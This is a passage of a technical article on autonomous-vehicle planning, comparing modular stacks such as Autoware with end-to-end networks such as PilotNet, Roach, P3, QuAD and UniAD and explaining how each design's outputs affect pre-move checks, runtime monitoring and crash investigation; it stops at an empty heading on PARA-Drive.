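# End-to-end and modular planning for autonomous vehicles: what the choice of output does to oversight

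## How a driving system turns sensor data into motion

An automated driving system reads cameras and other sensors many times a second and sends steering, throttle and brake signals to the vehicle. Engineers build these systems in two broad ways. A modular stack divides the work among separately built parts, usually perception, prediction, planning and control, and each part passes a defined message to the next. An end-to-end system is a neural network, or several joined networks, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving output. That output may be control commands (steering, throttle and brake values for the current instant) or a trajectory, which is a planned path with times attached that covers the next one to several seconds. The choice of output affects how the car drives and how much an engineer or crash investigator can see of what the car was about to do.

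### A parked van, stage by stage

Suppose a delivery van is parked on a two-lane street, blocking half of one lane. Autoware, an open-source modular stack, publishes the format of the messages its parts exchange, so a reader can follow how it handles this scene almost field by field.

Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Autoware's *Perception* page lists the inputs as point clouds from lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), camera images, radar detections, a map, and the car's position and speed. The main output is a list of objects. The van's entry gives the probability that the object exists, a probability for each class label (such as truck or car), its position and motion with their uncertainties, and its outline. A second output, the occupancy grid, divides the ground into cells and gives the probability that each contains an obstacle. Cells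 hidden from the sensors, such as those covering the strip of road behind the van, are marked "unknown".

Prediction estimates where other road users will go. The standard pipeline that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes predicts several seconds ahead. Autoware runs this step inside its perception component and attaches predicted paths to each object, with a confidence value for each path. The correct prediction for the van is that it will not move. An oncoming cyclist is harder to predict and matters more to what the car does next.

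Planning receives all of this together with the route. In Autoware's default setup, a rule-based module handles stationary obstacles, and it must first distinguish a parked van from one waiting in a queue. The tests in Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* include how long the vehicle has stood still, how near it is to a traffic light or crosswalk, and how far it has pulled over towards the kerb compared with how far it could have. The module leaves at least 0.7 m beside a parked vehicle, because somebody may open a door, and at least 0.2 m beside other stopped vehicles. It leaves up to 0.3 m more where the road has room.

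Suppose the van's near side lies on the centre of the lane and the car is 1.8 m wide. Ignoring a buffer for measurement noise, the car must move sideways 0.7 + 0.3 m for the margins and 0.9 m for half its width, or 1.9 m in all. In a lane 3.5 m wide, that puts its side about a metre into the oncoming lane, so the manoeuvre is possible only if a configuration setting permits use of that lane. If the setting forbids it, even the minimum margin does not fit, the module does nothing, and a separate obstacle-stop function has to halt the car.

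How early the car must start moving over follows from a limit on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as discomfort. For a sideways shift *l*, a jerk limit *j* and a speed *v*, the module computes the length of road as

$$L = 4v\left(\frac{l}{2j}\right)^{1/3}$$

The formula describes a shift in four equal phases, in which the sideways acceleration builds up, fades, builds up in the opposite direction and fades again. At 30 km/h, with an assumed jerk limit of 0.5 m/s³, the 1.9 m shift takes about five seconds and 41 m of road. The module also allows up to two seconds for the indicator before the shift begins. It checks for traffic in the lane the car would enter, and if the path is unsafe, it drops the manoeuvre and normally stops the car short of the van. An operator can set the module to propose the path and wait for human approval.

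According to Autoware's *Planning* page, the planning component outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions, each with a speed and an acceleration. A validator checks the trajectory before it leaves the component.

The tracking controller makes the car follow that trajectory. Autoware's *Control component design* describes a default setup in which the controller has two parts. One simulates the car's response a short way ahead and picks the steering that keeps it closest to the path, and the other corrects errors in speed. The resulting command, as listed on Autoware's *Control* page, contains a tyre angle and its rate of change, and a target speed, acceleration and jerk. An adapter then looks up the pedal positions that produce this acceleration in the particular vehicle. Because the command holds just a few numbers for the present moment, nobody could tell from it whether the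 car is passing the van or taking a gentle bend.

Each handover between modules also loses information. The van's entry has no field for blinking hazard lights or for a driver reaching for the door handle, so the planner cannot use either. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) write that errors also compound from module to module and that engineers tune each module to its own target, such as detection accuracy for perception or safety and comfort for planning. They grant that the modular design is easier to interpret and debug. The proposed remedy for the mismatched targets is to train the whole system for the final driving task.

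### Training and testing a policy

A learned driving policy maps what the system observes to what it does. The policy's action space is the set of outputs it can produce. Most policies are trained in one of two ways.

Imitation learning copies an expert, usually a human driver. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, takes recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a* and adjusts the network's parameters θ until the recorded actions become as probable as possible. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) writes this as

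$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where π is the policy. The known weakness is covariate shift. Careful drivers seldom drift to within a hand's breadth of a parked van, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of that position. A cloned policy that makes a small error lands in situations it has hardly seen, and errs more.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with trial and error. The policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. In *An End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Moghadam, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) deducted 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road, rewarded the policy for holding a target speed, and penalised lane changes that gained too little speed. Because a policy trained this way is likely to crash while learning,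 almost all the driving research that Chen and colleagues surveyed took place in simulators. Simulators can also supply exact positions and speeds that a real car's sensors do not deliver, and many policies depend on this privileged input.

Researchers test policies in two ways that measure different things. In open-loop evaluation, the system plans from recorded sensor data but never drives. Researchers compare its plan with what the human driver did, often as an average distance in metres. Suppose the recorded driver waited four seconds for the cyclist before passing the van. A plan that goes at once scores badly even if the gap was ample, while a plan that matches the recording except for passing 20 cm closer scores very well and may hit a mirror. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives, in simulation or on a road, and each action changes what it observes next. Only this kind of test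 shows whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks of closed-loop evaluation as the gap between simulator and reality, randomness between runs, and heavy computation.

### What "end-to-end" can mean

Guan and colleagues rightly call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. In its narrowest use, it means a network that reads sensor data and outputs control commands. The usual example is PilotNet, a 2016 network that turned front-camera images into steering commands.

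Many recent systems take in sensor data and output a trajectory, which a conventional controller then tracks. Even the most radical design in Autoware's *Autonomous Driving Stack Architecture*, a single network with no explicit perception or planning modules, outputs a trajectory for a controller to track. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a program that takes raw sensor data as input, outputs either a plan or control actions, and can be trained as a whole, from input to output. Under this definition, an end-to-end system can keep readable intermediate outputs, such as detected objects.

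Moghadam and colleagues acknowledge that they use "end-to-end" more loosely. Their policy's input is the recent movement of surrounding vehicles, taken from the simulator's ground truth with some noise added, rather than camera or lidar data. Its output describes a trajectory in Frenet coordinates, which measure distance along the road and sideways offset from a reference line. Here "end-to-end" covers only the middle of the pipeline, after perception and before control, so two systems with that label may share neither inputs nor outputs. The policy is better described as a learned planner with privileged input, and its results provide little evidence about whether a network can drive from pixels.

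### What a network outputs and what fixed code adds

Driving systems can also use several outputs other than a steering angle or a full trajectory, some of them intermediate between the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that long lists of waypoints (points the car should pass through) are hard to learn from accumulated reward because there are so many numbers to get right, whereas a few planning variables are easier to learn and still describe a stretch of future motion. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the output to two numbers. *A Reinforcement Learning-Boosted Motion Planning Framework* (Trauth, Hobmeier and Betz, 2024) keeps a conventional planner and uses learning only to set how it weighs its criteria.

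| Output | Learned part | Fixed code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control commands | Everything from the network's input to steering, throttle and brake | Conversion to the vehicle's own signals; limits on extreme values | PilotNet (steering only) |
| Waypoints or full trajectory | Where the car should be at several moments ahead | Tracking controller, plus any checks on the path | Single-network design in Autoware |
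| Terminal state | Speed, sideways position and arrival time at the end of the trajectory | Smooth curve from the present state to that end; tracking controller | Moghadam and colleagues |
| Acceleration and target sideways offset | How hard to speed up or brake, and how far to sit from the reference path | Check that the car can physically make the move, with correction of the offset; curve; tracking controller | Lim and colleagues |
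| Cost weights | How heavily to count jerk, collision risk, speed error and distance from the reference path | Generating candidate trajectories, testing, scoring and selecting them | Trauth and colleagues |
| Lane command | Left, right or stay | Choice of speed, search for a trajectory, tracking controller | Second agent in Moghadam and colleagues |

Fixed code limits what a bad output can do. In Trauth and colleagues' planner, unusual weights can lead to a timid or aggressive trajectory, but only from among candidates that have passed the planner's vehicle-motion and collision checks. Fixed code also restricts which motions a policy can specify. A policy that can only output left, right or stay cannot specify the 1.9 m needed to pass the parked van.

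An output can also be simple but uninformative. A set of cost weights doesn't show where the car will go until the planner has used them to choose a trajectory. Anyone who wants to inspect the car's next move often needs to look at something the fixed code produced.

### Three jobs of oversight

Oversight of a driving system consists of testing a move before it happens, monitoring the system while it drives, and reconstructing a decision afterwards.

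To check a planned motion before the car carries it out, a program needs a description of where the car will go. Given a trajectory past a van, it can measure the smallest gap between the two vehicles and reject the trajectory if that gap is under 0.7 m. Guan and colleagues list drivable area, collisions, comfort and route among the things such runtime checks can cover. If the output is only a tyre angle of four degrees, another program must simulate the car's path before the gap can be measured.

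Monitoring checks the whole system for signs of trouble as it runs, so what it can detect depends on what data the system exposes. The monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) reads the messages between modules, which include perception results, predicted paths, plans and control commands. If a single network output only control commands, the monitor could read only those. Autoware's own checkers watch for lane departure and imminent collision. Because they use perception data as well as the car's motion, they can raise an alarm regardless of what the planner outputs.

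If the car scrapes the van, an investigator can use a modular stack's logs to determine whether perception missed the van, placed it 30 cm too far to the right, or located it correctly while the planner accepted too small a gap. Each fault needs a different repair. With a single network, the investigator has the sensor recording and the output and can rerun the network on altered inputs, but has no intermediate record to read. Guan and colleagues warn that even jointly trained systems with internal modules can be harder to debug than a modular stack.

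In all three jobs, knowing what the car will do is different from knowing why, though writers on driving often call both "interpretability". Lim and colleagues object that control commands give no insight into the intended path. A trajectory meets that objection by showing the path, but it does not give the reason for it. Autoware's rule-based modules publish "planning factors", messages that give the reason a module is stopping, slowing or shifting the car, and an engineer can trace that reason to the conditions in the code that produced it.

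Autoware can also run with a learned planner in place of those rules. The trajectory comes out in the same format and may show the same 1.9 m shift past the van, and a validator can test it just as well. But the network may have responded to traffic cones rather than to the van, because cones happened to stand beside most of the parked vans in its training data. Chen and colleagues call this kind of error causal confusion. On a street with cones beside the van, a network that responds to cones would produce the same trajectory as one that responds to vans.

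## Learning steering, throttle and brake directly

A network usually learns to steer by behaviour cloning, from recordings that pair each camera image with the driver's steering angle. The network computes an angle from the image, and a loss function measures how far it is from the driver's. Training then uses backpropagation to calculate how much each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the difference, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough images, the network produces usable angles for stretches of road that were not in its training data. The procedure needs no labels for lanes, vehicles or paths, and the trained network has no output that describes them.

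### From ALVINN to Roach

The design goes back to a van at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989). The van's small network had 1,217 inputs: a 30-by-32 camera image, an 8-by-32 laser range image, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment earlier. These fed 29 hidden units, which are intermediate values computed from all the inputs, and the hidden units fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs stood for turns from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the turn with the highest value. The last output gave the road's relative brightness, which became an input for the next image.

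Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images because it would have been hard to collect enough variety in real ones. On new artificial images, the network came within two steps of the correct turn about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. Conventional image-processing software at the same university had reached twice that speed, but it ran on a faster computer and took many months to develop. The network took half an hour to train once the image generator existed.

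Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, repeated the idea at NVIDIA with 72 hours of human driving and a nine-layer network of about 250,000 weights. Their training target was 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in metres. This number does not depend on the geometry of a particular car, and it passes smoothly through zero when the road is straight. Training minimised the mean squared error over *N* images:

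$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{\hat r_i}-\frac{1}{r_i}\right)^2$$

where the hat marks the network's value. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation the team counted six seconds for each human takeover. If takeovers on the road lasted as long, 98% works out at one every five minutes. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, add that this network, PilotNet, left the car's speed to adaptive cruise control.

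*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) describes Roach, a driver for the CARLA simulator that learned to control both steering and speed by reinforcement learning. Roach outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration, with negative values for braking. It was trained on a map seen from above rather than on camera images. The simulator draws this map from exact data, showing the drivable area, route, lane lines, recent positions of other road users, traffic lights and stop signs. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal from rewards is too weak to train the deep image-processing networks that driving needs.

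Roach's training method, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second network to estimate the value *V* of a situation, meaning the total reward still to come. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out the simplest version of the signal that results, the advantage of an action:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

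Here *r* is the reward for this step (no longer a radius), *s* is the situation, and γ discounts later rewards. If an action turns out better than the estimate, *A* is positive and training makes that action more likely. A cap on each update keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

This was not enough by itself, because a plain version of the method learned to stand still as the most rewarding strategy. Zhang and colleagues added a training term that acts on the last 100 steps before a failure. If the failure was a collision or a red-light offence, the term pushes the policy towards braking, and if the car got stuck, it pushes the policy towards accelerating. With dense traffic in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, Roach completed 83% of routes without a collision or a blockage, against 81% for a rule-based driver that also had exact data. On a score that also deducts for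 offences such as running red lights, Roach reached 90 and the rule-based driver 70.

Roach depends on privileged input, so Zhang and colleagues used it as a teacher for a second network, which received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. This student learned to reproduce Roach's action probabilities and some of its internal values. It is the part of the project that is "end-to-end" in the narrow sense, and it completed 78% of the same routes. A more basic student that copied the rule-based driver completed 28%, in part because it stopped at reflections in badly rendered puddles.

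The choice of action space affects performance even when every option is a control command. Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, trained a small two-wheeled robot to follow a lane from camera images. After the same amount of training, policies that could set any speed for each wheel, including reverse, performed worse than policies that could only steer, or only brake from full speed. The unrestricted policies had to learn that most of the available motions were useless.

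### Reasons to skip the plan

The main argument for the design is that a single network can't lose information between modules. In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues gave this loss as their reason for avoiding modules. A single network that reads camera pixels at least receives the parked van's hazard lights, though whether it responds to them depends on its training. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had also objected that engineers choose intermediate targets such as lane detection because people can interpret them, which does not guarantee the best driving.

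The 2020 paper gives the example of a highway bridge that a rule-based system could cross, followed 50 m later by heavily patched paving where the engineers expected such a system to fail. They did not test a rule-based system on the road. The argument for learning over hand-written rules applies equally to a network that turns pixels into a trajectory. By 2020, NVIDIA had kept the single network and replaced its steering output with a trajectory.

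Zhang and colleagues chose control commands even though they accepted that waypoints would have made the learning problem easier. Their reason was that the controller researchers usually pair with waypoints in the CARLA simulator follows them unreliably and needs a lot of tuning, and a better one would need a model of the simulated car's dynamics, which CARLA does not directly provide. A policy that outputs commands learns how the car responds as part of the task, which avoids errors in following a planned path. This reason is weaker outside the simulator, because a manufacturer has a model of its own car. Chen and colleagues point out that a network that outputs commands directly specialises in the dynamics of one vehicle, and that its separate predictions at successive moments can add up to a discontinuous manoeuvre.

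### Where two degrees of steering leads

NVIDIA's engineers gave three reasons for abandoning the steering output. The path a steering angle produces depends on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. The current angle gives no information about where the car is likely to go next. A system that produces only steering is also hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector.

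The second reason is easiest to appreciate with numbers. The figures here are the author's arithmetic, for a car that rolls without tyre slip. Take a speed *v* of 15 m/s (54 km/h), a wheelbase *b* of 2.8 m and a front-wheel angle δ of 2 degrees. If the car starts out parallel to the road and holds the angle for a time *t*, it moves sideways by

$$y(t) = \frac{b}{\tan\delta}\left(1-\cos\frac{v\,t\tan\delta}{b}\right)$$

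The fraction in front is the turning radius, about 80 m. In 0.1 s, roughly how long one command lasts, the car moves 1.4 cm sideways. If the steering angle stays the same for 2 s, the car moves about 5.5 m sideways, or more than one and a half lanes.

Holding a steering angle of 2 degrees is correct on a bend with a radius of 80 m. On a straight road, the same angle could begin a lane change, in which the car steers 2 degrees one way for about 1.1 s and then 2 degrees the other way for the same time, moving 3.5 m sideways. If the car never steers back, it leaves the road. At ten commands a second, the first eleven commands are identical in all three cases. On the straight road, a car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane crosses the lane line after about 0.8 s, before the commands begin to differ. A filter on single commands could cap the steering angle, but it would have to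 allow 2 degrees, which is an ordinary value.

The system doesn't store the rest of the manoeuvre anywhere else either. The 2016 network computed each command from a single image, with no record of the previous command or plan for the next. To find out where the car would be in two seconds, a monitor would have to generate the images the camera was going to capture and run the network on each.

### Small errors that grow

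Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad covariate shift can get for a cloned policy. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visits. Over *T* steps its expected cost *J*, with each step costing at most 1, satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

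where π* is the expert. One factor of *T* arises because an error can happen at any step, and the other because a single error can spoil every step that follows. At ten commands a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With ε at one in 10,000, errors that had no after-effects would average 0.06 a minute, while the bound allows 36. This is a worst case, though the authors cite constructed problems that reach it. A car that returns to the lane centre by itself after a wobble does far better.

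The effect appeared in a test with a kart-racing game, on a track with no barriers. The policy was trained to copy an expert human player, and it steered five times a second using a tiny version of the screen image. Training on more laps by the expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. The remedy, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the current policy drive while the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy gets into. The next policy then trains on everything collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart stopped falling off.

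NVIDIA had the same problem with a wheeled robot on a bicycle path. Its training images included artificially shifted views, paired with steering that led back to the centre, but no rotated ones. The robot drifted off the path after a few tens of metres. Once the engineers added rotated views, it stayed on. DAgger is difficult to use with human drivers because people find it hard to give the right steering angle for an image when they are not driving. An automated expert such as Roach can label any number of situations, and the camera-based student it taught went through five rounds of DAgger.

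This also applies to policies that copy recorded trajectories, since they too train on situations the expert encountered but drive in situations that result from their own actions.

### Cues that accompany the right action

More training data of the same kind may not fix causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a thought experiment in which a camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can match the recorded driving closely by braking when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off because the network hasn't braked, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is masked, the same network has to use the pedestrian as its cue to brake.

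The experiments used simple control tasks and video games. One set of policies received the ordinary input, and another also received the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small symbol in a corner of the screen. Both sets predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When the policies had to perform the tasks themselves, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but scored worse.

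De Haan and colleagues cite another group's experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's own past positions fitted the held-back recordings better than one that did not. When driving in the game, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269 in the table's units), with 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions, but this policy did worse on all the driving measures. Engineers who compared the two policies only on recordings (open-loop testing) would have picked the worse driver.

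In one common failure, a network that receives the car's speed can learn to stay stopped, because in most recordings a stationary car is still stationary a moment later. It then waits through a green light. The simplest defence is to withhold inputs that reveal the car's own motion. Many policies use a single image for this reason, but they then have trouble judging how fast other vehicles are moving. Other researchers hide the car's past motion in half of the training examples, or give extra weight to the moments when the driver's action changes. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found which subset gave good behaviour by letting the network act or by querying the expert.

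According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case of causal confusion has needed its own fix or burdensome queries to an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Some researchers attribute the failures to covariate shift instead. The two explanations overlap, since a false cue causes failures only when the policy's own driving breaks the link between cue and action. But covariate shift calls for recording more situations, while causal confusion calls for finding and removing the false cue.

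### Looking inside the network

ALVINN was small enough that Pomerleau could draw the weights running into and out of single hidden units and inspect them by eye. A typical unit responded to roads in one, two or three particular positions after training on roads of one width, and to one edge of the road after training on roads of many widths. NVIDIA's network has 250,000 weights, too many to read this way. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), a study of that network, also notes that no hard boundary separates the layers that extract features from those that act as a controller. An investigator therefore cannot identify the layer where perception ended and steering began.

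A saliency map is meant to show which parts of a camera image mattered most to the output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. NVIDIA's method averages the values in each image-processing layer into one picture, enlarges these pictures to a common size and multiplies them together, so a region stays bright only if it was active in every layer. On a residential street without markings, NVIDIA's map highlighted the lower parts of parked cars. At a busy junction, it highlighted the painted lines along the direction of travel and left out most of the crosswalk.

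Such a map is plausible, but it is easy to read too much into it. NVIDIA's calculation leaves out the last layers, which turn image features into a driving output, so it can show that the network responded strongly to a region but not that the region changed the output. The map also doesn't show how the network uses the region. Bright pixels on a parked van could mean that the network treats the van as an obstacle or that it uses the van to locate the edge of the road.

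Attention maps come from networks that contain an explicit weighting step. The network computes a score *e* for each region or nearby vehicle, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the regions' features *f*:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$$

The map displays the weights α, which the network itself used, unlike the values in a saliency map. But earlier layers may have mixed information from the whole image into each region's features, and later layers may not use all of the sum. Chen and colleagues consider the validity of saliency maps hard to assess and the faithfulness of attention maps limited, meaning that an attention map may not reflect what determined the output.

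Changing the input and watching how the vehicle drives gives firmer evidence than diagrams of the network's connections. Pomerleau's diagrams showed small but sensible connections from the laser range finder. Obstacles beside the expected road raised a unit's activation, and obstacles on the road lowered it. He then fed the network a constant range image with no obstacles, and it drove about as well as before. The diagrams could not have settled whether the van needed the sensor. Similar tests work on much newer systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites findings that robot models which take camera images and written instructions barely react when the wording of the instruction changes.

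*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) states that end-to-end learning does not let a user trace the cause of a bad decision. NVIDIA's engineers did trace such a cause once, with a network that output trajectories. In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept improving in the company's simulator but drove less steadily on real roads. The simulator shifted and rotated recorded images to show the view from a different position, which distorted lampposts and other upright objects. The training images had the same distortions, which the team had not considered a major problem in 2016. But the distortions revealed where the human driver had been, and the networks had learned to follow that path.

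The engineers found the clue by accident, when some recordings of lane changes slipped into the simulator tests and networks trained only to stay in lane changed lanes perfectly. They then had a driver cover the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran each network on both recordings. A network that used the road would keep to the centre both times. On a scale from 0% (no influence from the image distortions) to 100% (copying the human's offset completely), networks often scored above 50%. The scores fell below 5% when the team changed the training target from the human's path to hand-labelled lane centres. The networks apparently also picked up single-pixel traces too faint for people to see, and a highlighted image would not have helped anyone recognise them.

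## Modular stacks and jointly trained stacks with readable intermediate outputs

NVIDIA's engineers needed luck and a specially driven stretch of highway to find out what their network was responding to. An engineer working on a modular stack can start from the messages passed between modules, which include object boxes, predicted paths and a persistent identity number for each object. Many planners also log cost terms. Such a planner generates candidate trajectories, penalizes each one for harsh acceleration, coming close to other road users or crossing a lane line, and picks the candidate with the lowest total cost.

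### Placing a fault

Suppose the car pulls out to pass the parked van, and an oncoming cyclist has to brake. The engineer works backwards from the car's motion. The car followed its planned trajectory closely, so the tracking controller was not at fault. The planner gave that trajectory almost no penalty for collision risk, which is why it did not wait. The cyclist's bounding box matches the lidar points to within 10 cm, so the perception module located the cyclist accurately. But the prediction module gave 90% confidence to a path that turned into a side street, and the cyclist rode straight on. To confirm this, the engineer replaces the predicted path with the one the cyclist took and reruns the planner. If the planner now waits, the wrong prediction explains its decision.

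This substitution works because the message has a defined meaning, so a person can write down what it should have contained. But it tests only one decision, because once the car waits, the recorded traffic no longer matches what the car would have encountered.

Some faults do not belong to any one module. Suppose perception places a cyclist correctly but gets the heading wrong by 5 degrees. At 5 m/s the cyclist covers 20 m in four seconds, and a straight path drawn from the wrong heading ends 1.7 m to one side of the true one. That is enough for the predicted path to be clear of the car when the true path is not. Perception would pass a detection test that checks only the centre of the box, the prediction module extends the box it receives, and the planner keeps the required distance from the predicted path. No module fails its own test, although an engineer can see where the error entered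 and how it grew.

Other errors come from what a module leaves out. A detector gives every possible object a confidence score, and the software discards objects below a cut-off, because a low cut-off would let through many objects that aren't there. Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* that a real object scoring just under the cut-off then never reaches the planner. Companies add a separate fail-safe system to catch such misses, but it is then unclear which system to trust when the two disagree. Biswas, Casas and colleagues (2024) add in *QuAD* that the detector's uncertainty never reaches the prediction module, which in turn can compute only a few possible paths per object. Boxes also lose details of an object's shape. If the van has its loading ramp down, a box must either leave out the ramp or cover free road beside it.

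### Planning on a map of probabilities

Sadat and colleagues' system, P3, replaces the list of objects with an occupancy map that has no confidence cut-off. A network receives ten lidar sweeps and a detailed street map. The occupancy map covers an area 140 m long and 80 m wide in cells of 0.4 m. For each cell, the network estimates the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian occupies it now and at half-second steps up to five seconds ahead. Separate layers distinguish, for example, oncoming vehicles from parked ones, and some layers cover road users hidden from the sensors.

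The planner samples candidate trajectories and computes a safety cost for each trajectory τ:

$$C_{\text{safe}}(\tau)=\sum_{t,c}\left(a_c\,p_{c,t}+b_c\,v_t\,p^{+}_{c,t}\right)$$

Here *p* is the highest probability, for class *c*, in any cell the car would cover at time *t*, and *p*⁺ is the same probability with a safety margin added around the car. The car's speed is *v*, and the weights *a* and *b* are learned. The first term penalises driving into cells that may be occupied, and the second penalises driving fast close to them. If the network gives the van a probability of 0.3, a detector with a cut-off of 0.4 would omit it, but P3 still penalises driving through it. Further terms cover lane boundaries, red lights, comfort and progress along the route.

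The lidar data reaches the planner only through the readable map, so the plan depends on the map through a formula that an engineer can recompute. Sadat and colleagues trained the network and the cost weights together. One training objective gives the human driver's trajectory a lower cost than the alternatives, with a larger margin for alternatives that collide. Another keeps the map close to what happened.

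Their ablation, a comparison of versions with parts changed or removed, separates the effect of the occupancy map from that of joint training. With boxes, predicted paths and separately trained modules, 2.94% of planned trajectories collided within five seconds in recorded scenes. Joint training alone lowered the rate to 2.21%, occupancy maps alone lowered it to 1.96%, and the two together lowered it to 1.78%. Switching to occupancy maps therefore helped more than joint training. In another version, the separately trained modules still predicted paths but drew them onto a grid for the planner, which gave a rate of 2.36%. Some of the benefit evidently came from the form in which the planner received the predictions.

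The closed-loop test used 80 simulated scenes in which hidden vehicles emerged at a junction and did not give way. P3 crashed in 9.8% of runs, compared with 18.5% for the jointly trained version with predicted paths. That is roughly eight crashes compared with fifteen, so chance may account for part of the gap.

Biswas and colleagues' QuAD reverses the order of work. It samples candidate trajectories first and then computes occupancy only at points on and around the car's outline along those trajectories. Rounding the points to a half-metre grid removes so many duplicates that the computing time falls from about 700 to 250 milliseconds, though collisions rise from about 1% to 2%. The collision cost is

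$$w_{\text{col}}\sum_{t}(T-t)\max_{q}\psi(q)$$

where ψ is the estimated occupancy at a point *q* inside the car's outline and *T* is the length of the plan. The factor *T* − *t* makes an early collision more expensive than a late one.

QuAD crashed in 2.1% of about 200 difficult closed-loop highway scenarios, P3 in 6.8%, and a planner that worked from detected objects in 10.0%. However, a readable map can still be wrong, and another system with a readable occupancy map and the same kind of planner crashed in 30.5%.

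QuAD is less jointly trained than P3. Biswas and colleagues trained the occupancy network first and froze it before training the cost weights, to keep the map interpretable. This precaution is reasonable because if the planning target can change the perception network, training may improve the plan by distorting the map, for instance by marking free road as occupied wherever human drivers seldom go. P3 guards against this only by continuing to train the map on what really happened.

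With either system, an engineer can list how each candidate trajectory scored and see why the planner chose the one it did. If the car hits the van because the network estimated an occupancy of 0.02 where the van stood, the fault lies in the occupancy network. But establishing why the network produced 0.02 is as hard as establishing why PilotNet steered left. Unlike boxes, the occupancy map also doesn't record which road user is which. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* that a planner therefore cannot easily work out how a particular cyclist will respond to the car.

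### UniAD and its unreadable messages

Hu and colleagues' system, UniAD, keeps both boxes and occupancy but passes most information between modules in another form. It takes images from cameras around the car and a command to turn left, turn right or keep forward. A shared network converts the images into bird's-eye-view features, a 200 by 200 grid over the ground with 256 numbers in each cell. People cannot read these numbers. Other modules then detect and track road users, map the lanes and crossings, predict six possible paths for each road user, and forecast occupancy.

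Each module can display its result, but it mainly passes on queries, each a list of 256 learned numbers that stands for one road user or road feature. The prediction module receives the van's query along with its position. Hu and colleagues argue that queries reduce the effect of upstream errors because they draw on more of the scene than a box does. But with queries, an engineer can no longer trace a fault by substituting the correct output, since nobody knows what the 256 numbers should have been.

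The car has a query of its own, which picks up information from the others in the prediction module. The planner combines it with the command and the bird's-eye-view features and outputs six waypoints covering three seconds. A fixed optimisation step then looks for a trajectory τ that stays near the network's trajectory but away from cells with predicted occupancy *Ô*:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\;\lambda_{\text{coord}}\lVert\tau-\hat\tau\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t D(\tau_t,\hat O^t)$$

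The penalty *D* is high near occupied cells. The occupancy map is the only readable output that the planner uses directly. Boxes and lanes affect the plan only through the queries and features used to produce them.

UniAD also uses confidence cut-offs. Hu and colleagues specify that it drops a new object that scores below 0.4 and a tracked object that stays below 0.35 for two seconds. A dropped object can still influence the plan through the bird's-eye-view features. Hu and colleagues report a scene in which the plan remained reasonable although the tracker had missed objects, and they count this as a strength. It helps the car drive, but it also means that the car can steer around a van that its display does not show, using information that the display does not contain.

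In their ablations, linking the modules reduced collisions. The average collision rate on recorded drives was 0.77% for a planner trained with no intermediate tasks, 0.94% when the tasks were trained side by side on shared features but not linked, and 0.43% for the full system. In a separate comparison, the occupancy step cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, but moved the plan slightly further from the human driver's path.

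### PARA-Drive and modules that run in parallel

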